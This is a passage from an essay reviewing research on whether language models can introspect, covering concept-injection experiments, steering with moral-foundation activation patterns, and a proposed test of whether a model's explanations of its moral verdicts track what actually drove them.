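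The similarity score is also a poor test of any one model. Scores in the accurate group had a standard deviation of 0.26, so an adapter one standard deviation below that group's average would score 0.08, the average for the inaccurate group. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate adapter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which gets the right answer by an ungrounded route. Every accurate adapter also used the later copy of the model, so that copy's additional training could account for some of the difference between the groups.

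This work covers only fictional characters' preferences about hotels and household appliances. Its main value for studying moral judgment is its method, which doesn't require knowing whether a self-report is true. Researchers could train an adapter to favour the young over the old in driverless car dilemmas, then measure whether the model's verdicts and self-reports rely on the same parts. If the model had learned to say "every life counts equally" from other training, the two should show little overlap.

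### Noticing an injected thought

Another approach is to add a pattern to the network's activations and ask the model whether it notices. Lindsey told Claude models that researchers could inject "thoughts" this way, then asked whether they detected one. To get a pattern for "bread", for example, he recorded the activations as the model read "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He counted a trial as a success only if the model reported a thought before writing the word and identified the thought correctly.

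At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect a thought. It did best with abstract nouns, including "justice" and "betrayal". In many of the failures, the model simply denied detecting a thought, but in some, the injected concept influenced the wording of the denial. After an injection of "ocean", it answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

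Naming the injected concept is less impressive than detecting that something was injected. A pattern for bread makes the word "bread" more likely, so the model may say it for that reason alone. It is harder to explain in this way why the model says "yes" when asked about an injection, since bread has no obvious connection with having one's activations altered. The pattern might have made the model more inclined to say yes to anything, but when Lindsey injected the same patterns before unrelated questions whose answer was no, the model did not say yes more often.

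The prompt also helped the model a great deal by telling it what kind of influence to look for. When Lindsey just asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 answers showed any sign of noticing the concept. Someone who asks an assistant to explain a moral verdict usually can't tell it which hidden influence to look for.

Singh and colleagues argue that even the successes may show only that the model can detect when something is unusual. In Lindsey's experiment, "my activations were altered" and "my current state is unusual" were true on the same trials. They therefore added trials in which they left the activations alone but used the prompt to push the model towards a concept, with lines such as "You are obsessed with X." Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had passed the original test, but they often reported injected thoughts on these trials too. When the researchers offered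 a separate answer for manipulation through the prompt, Llama performed near chance and mostly answered that its activations had been altered, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also passed the original test and failed the new one. The researchers could not test Claude because its activations are accessible only inside Anthropic.

This is a good reason not to say that these models monitor their own activations, but it is a weaker objection to grounding. A person who hears ringing may not know whether it comes from the room or from their own ears, but their report still depends on the ringing. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could represent the contents of its states but not how they got there. With moral judgments, however, the user often wants to know the source. "I gave loyalty a lot of weight" means one thing if the model did so because the user's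 message urged it to be loyal, and another if it would have done so anyway.

### From an injected pattern to the word "yes"

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the parts of Gemma 3 27B that produce these reports. They injected patterns for 500 concepts and found two groups of features (components that an interpretability tool extracts from the network's activity). "Gate" features normally push the answer towards "no". Hundreds of thousands of "evidence carriers" each respond to a particular kind of disturbance. An injected pattern activates some of these carriers, which suppress the gates and allow the model to report a disturbance.

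The researchers tested this account by changing the gates directly. The model reported an injected pattern in 39.5% of trials. When they reset the gates to their normal level but left the pattern in place, the rate fell to 10.1%. When they set the gates as an injection would but injected nothing, the model reported an injected thought in up to 25.1% of trials. Its reports therefore depend on the gates, which usually respond to a real disturbance but can be activated without one.

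Resetting the gates had much less effect on the model's ability to name the concept. When the researchers began the model's answer with a statement that it had detected a thought, the model named the right concept 57.7% of the time with the gates unchanged and 46.2% with them reset. Noticing an influence and identifying it seem to be largely separate abilities. A model might correctly report that something affected its verdict, then confabulate about what it was.

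Macar and colleagues also give evidence that injections do more than push the model towards answering "yes". They injected the difference between two concepts, such as bread minus justice, and then the reverse. If detection depended on a single "yes" direction, the model could detect at most one of the two. But it detected both in 23.3% of pairs made from concepts it was good at detecting. They also cite a contrary result for an older model, Mistral-22B, in which steering shifted answers to questions such as "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" about as much as answers about injected thoughts. Injections may therefore do no more than push towards "yes" in some models, but not in all.

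After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo-3.1-32B claimed injections at least as often when there were none as when there were, and it could first tell the difference after preference training. To find out why, the researchers ran short preference training of their own, after which the rate of correct detections was 14.4 percentage points higher than the rate of false alarms. When they shuffled the preferred and rejected responses, the gap was 0.6 points. Any one subject in the training data was enough to produce some of the effect, and no single subject was necessary. The model therefore did not need text about introspection to learn this, and the ability to report on internal states can evidently arise as a by-product of training for something else.

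Training can also hide the ability. Models learn to deny having thoughts or inner states, and Macar and colleagues suspected that this was suppressing correct reports. They tested Gemma at a lower injection strength than in the main tests. When they removed the activation pattern associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. A single pattern trained to improve the reports raised detection by 74.7 points on new concepts without adding any false alarms. They think it mostly made the model more assertive, rather than giving it a new mechanism. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes something similar in a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, which usually denied injections that its inner layers had registered. Including accurate information about introspection in the prompt raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%. A model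 that says it has no access to its reasons may therefore also be giving a trained reply, so its denial is weak evidence of what it could report.

Still, this does little to help a model explain an ordinary moral judgment. The carriers respond to disturbances, and a standing preference isn't one. If GPT-5.2 tends to spare women, that tendency is part of how it normally processes a dilemma, so the carriers may have nothing unusual to detect. People have much the same difficulty noticing a bias they have always had.

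On 4 December, Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of work on concept injection in *LLM Introspection* and reran existing experiments on a wide range of models. He describes the results as "fairly messy". He thinks much of what looks like introspection can be explained without it, which generally weakens the case that models introspect. He also tested how far models' denials of having mental states affect the results. He doesn't reach a definite conclusion, because outsiders can't examine the most promising models. But since other explanations cover similar behaviour in open models, he thinks researchers inside the companies now need to show that their models are different. That seems fair, because Lindsey's best results come from Claude, while the most detailed criticism is based on models that may work differently.

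### Moral concepts inside the network

To run this kind of experiment on moral judgment, researchers need to know which patterns correspond to moral considerations. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns corresponding to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, the five moral concerns in a psychological theory called moral foundations theory. They studied 14 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, of which half had only been pretrained and half had been trained further.

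For each moral foundation, researchers averaged a model's activations over about 200 short scenarios in which someone violates it, then subtracted the average for other scenarios. They tested the resulting patterns on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all seven pretrained models, posts about a foundation matched its pattern better than comparison posts did. Authority was the easiest to separate and loyalty the hardest. The weakest results were only slightly better than chance, so even a real pattern can be an unreliable guide to which foundation a single text involves.

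Later training changed the patterns but did not create them. It made care more distinct in the smaller Llama model and all five moral foundations less distinct in the smallest Qwen model. A model that said fine-tuning taught it to recognise disloyalty would probably be wrong, because the pattern was already there after pretraining. Fine-tuning could still have determined how much disloyalty counts in its verdicts.

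The researchers then steered the models with these patterns. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the model's score for that foundation on a moral questionnaire rose or fell roughly in proportion to the steering strength. They also broke the patterns down into narrower features. In one Llama model, care separated into features for physical suffering and for emotional distress. Steering with small sets of the narrower features usually moved the scores more than steering with the whole pattern.

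Yu and colleagues conclude that the patterns causally control moral behaviour, but a questionnaire mostly measures what a model says about its values. A model whose loyalty score rises might also start to excuse people who lie for their friends, or it might only agree more readily with sentences about loyalty. The second possibility is serious because the pattern came from texts about loyalty.

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this distinction for a non-moral trait. They applied the same pattern at the same strength while a model answered a questionnaire about risk and while it performed a task that involved taking risks. Across four open models and nine ways of finding the patterns, the patterns that changed the model's answers were largely separate from those that changed its behavior. A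 pattern that makes a model describe itself as cautious may therefore have little effect on the risks it takes.

Earlier work by Wang and colleagues seemed to point the other way. When they trained Gemma 3 12B on safe or risky choices, a single pattern reproduced both the choices and the model's description of itself. The studies used different models, tasks and ways of finding the pattern, so their results need not conflict. In Atkinson's comparison, the same model relied on more similar parts for choosing and reporting after longer training, which shows how both results could be true. For moral concepts, researchers would have to measure each pattern's effect on verdicts rather than infer it from a questionnaire.

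### Steering a verdict and asking for the reason

Researchers could test moral self-report directly by steering a model's verdict with a moral concept, then asking the model why it reached that verdict. Suppose a model reads about an employee who finds out that a close friend has been taking money from the till. It normally answers that the employee should report the friend, but it usually answers that the employee should keep quiet if the researchers inject an activation pattern for loyalty while it reads the case. Because the researchers know what changed the verdict, they can tell what an accurate explanation would have to mention.

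Researchers would first need to check how the pattern affects verdicts. Yu and colleagues found that steering moral foundations also shifted the models' political self-descriptions, so a pattern labelled "loyalty" may change more than loyalty. Testing the steered model on altered cases would help. If it favors protecting the thief only when he is a friend, loyalty is a good description of the influence. If it also favors protecting a stranger, the pattern may have made the model lenient in general, in which case an explanation that cited loyalty would be wrong.

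The timing of the injection also matters, because if the pattern is still active when the model explains itself, the model will tend to talk about loyalty whatever produced its verdict. *Kimi's Room (Preliminary Results)* (Kalfus, 2026) describes a way to avoid this in experiments on emotion. Kalfus injects the pattern only while the model processes a fixed answer to an unrelated question, such as how a doorknob latch works, and asks about emotion afterwards. In the moral test, the researchers would inject the loyalty pattern while the model reads the case and gives its verdict, then stop before asking for the reason. The model could still draw on the activations it had stored while judging.

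Even then, a model that cites loyalty may just be inferring it from its own answer, since any reader could connect "Keep quiet about your friend" with loyalty. The researchers should therefore give the model the same conversation, word for word, with no injection at any point, and ask it the same question. If it cites loyalty just as often, the text alone explains the report. Lindsey's experiment with inserted words likewise kept the conversation the same and changed only the earlier activations.

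The stored activations might also make the model mention loyalty without any connection to its verdict. To measure this, the researchers could ask it to explain a verdict that the conversation attributes to another model. The effect that interests them is then

(own, stored − own, fresh) − (other, stored − other, fresh),

where each term is the share of explanations that cite loyalty. "Own" and "other" refer to whose verdict the model is explaining, and "stored" and "fresh" to whether the steered activations are available. With invented figures of 80% and 60% for its own verdict and 55% and 50% for the other model's, the effect would be 20 − 5 = 15 points. Looking only at the 80% would greatly exaggerate the model's self-knowledge.

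A better question might be one whose answer doesn't involve the word "loyalty". The researchers could ask, "Would you have given the same verdict if the thief had been a stranger?" and find the right answer by running the steered model on that version. A pattern for loyalty has no obvious way to produce a correct "no" by itself, just as an injected thought has no obvious way to make a model report noticing it. Some questions should have "yes" as the right answer, such as whether the verdict would have been the same if the shop sold shoes, so that a general tendency to say "no" isn't mistaken for knowledge.

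Two further comparisons would help address the objections to concept injection. One replaces the loyalty pattern with an irrelevant pattern of the same strength, because any disturbance might make the model express doubt about its verdict. The other leaves the activations unchanged and tells the model in the prompt to put loyalty first, as in Singh's experiment. If the model gives the same explanation whether loyalty was injected or prompted, the explanation could still be right that loyalty decided the verdict, but it would not identify whether the emphasis on loyalty came from the model's instructions.

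Success would show that a model can report an influence that researchers have just introduced. Its own preferences might be harder to report, since they are always present and training may have taught it to describe them in a standard way. The researchers could therefore also do the reverse: find a consideration that already affects the model's verdicts, such as the victims' gender, weaken the corresponding pattern while the model judges, and see whether its explanations change along with its verdicts. If GPT-5.2 stopped favouring women but still cited its reluctance to swerve in the same words, that explanation would not have depended on what was deciding the verdict.
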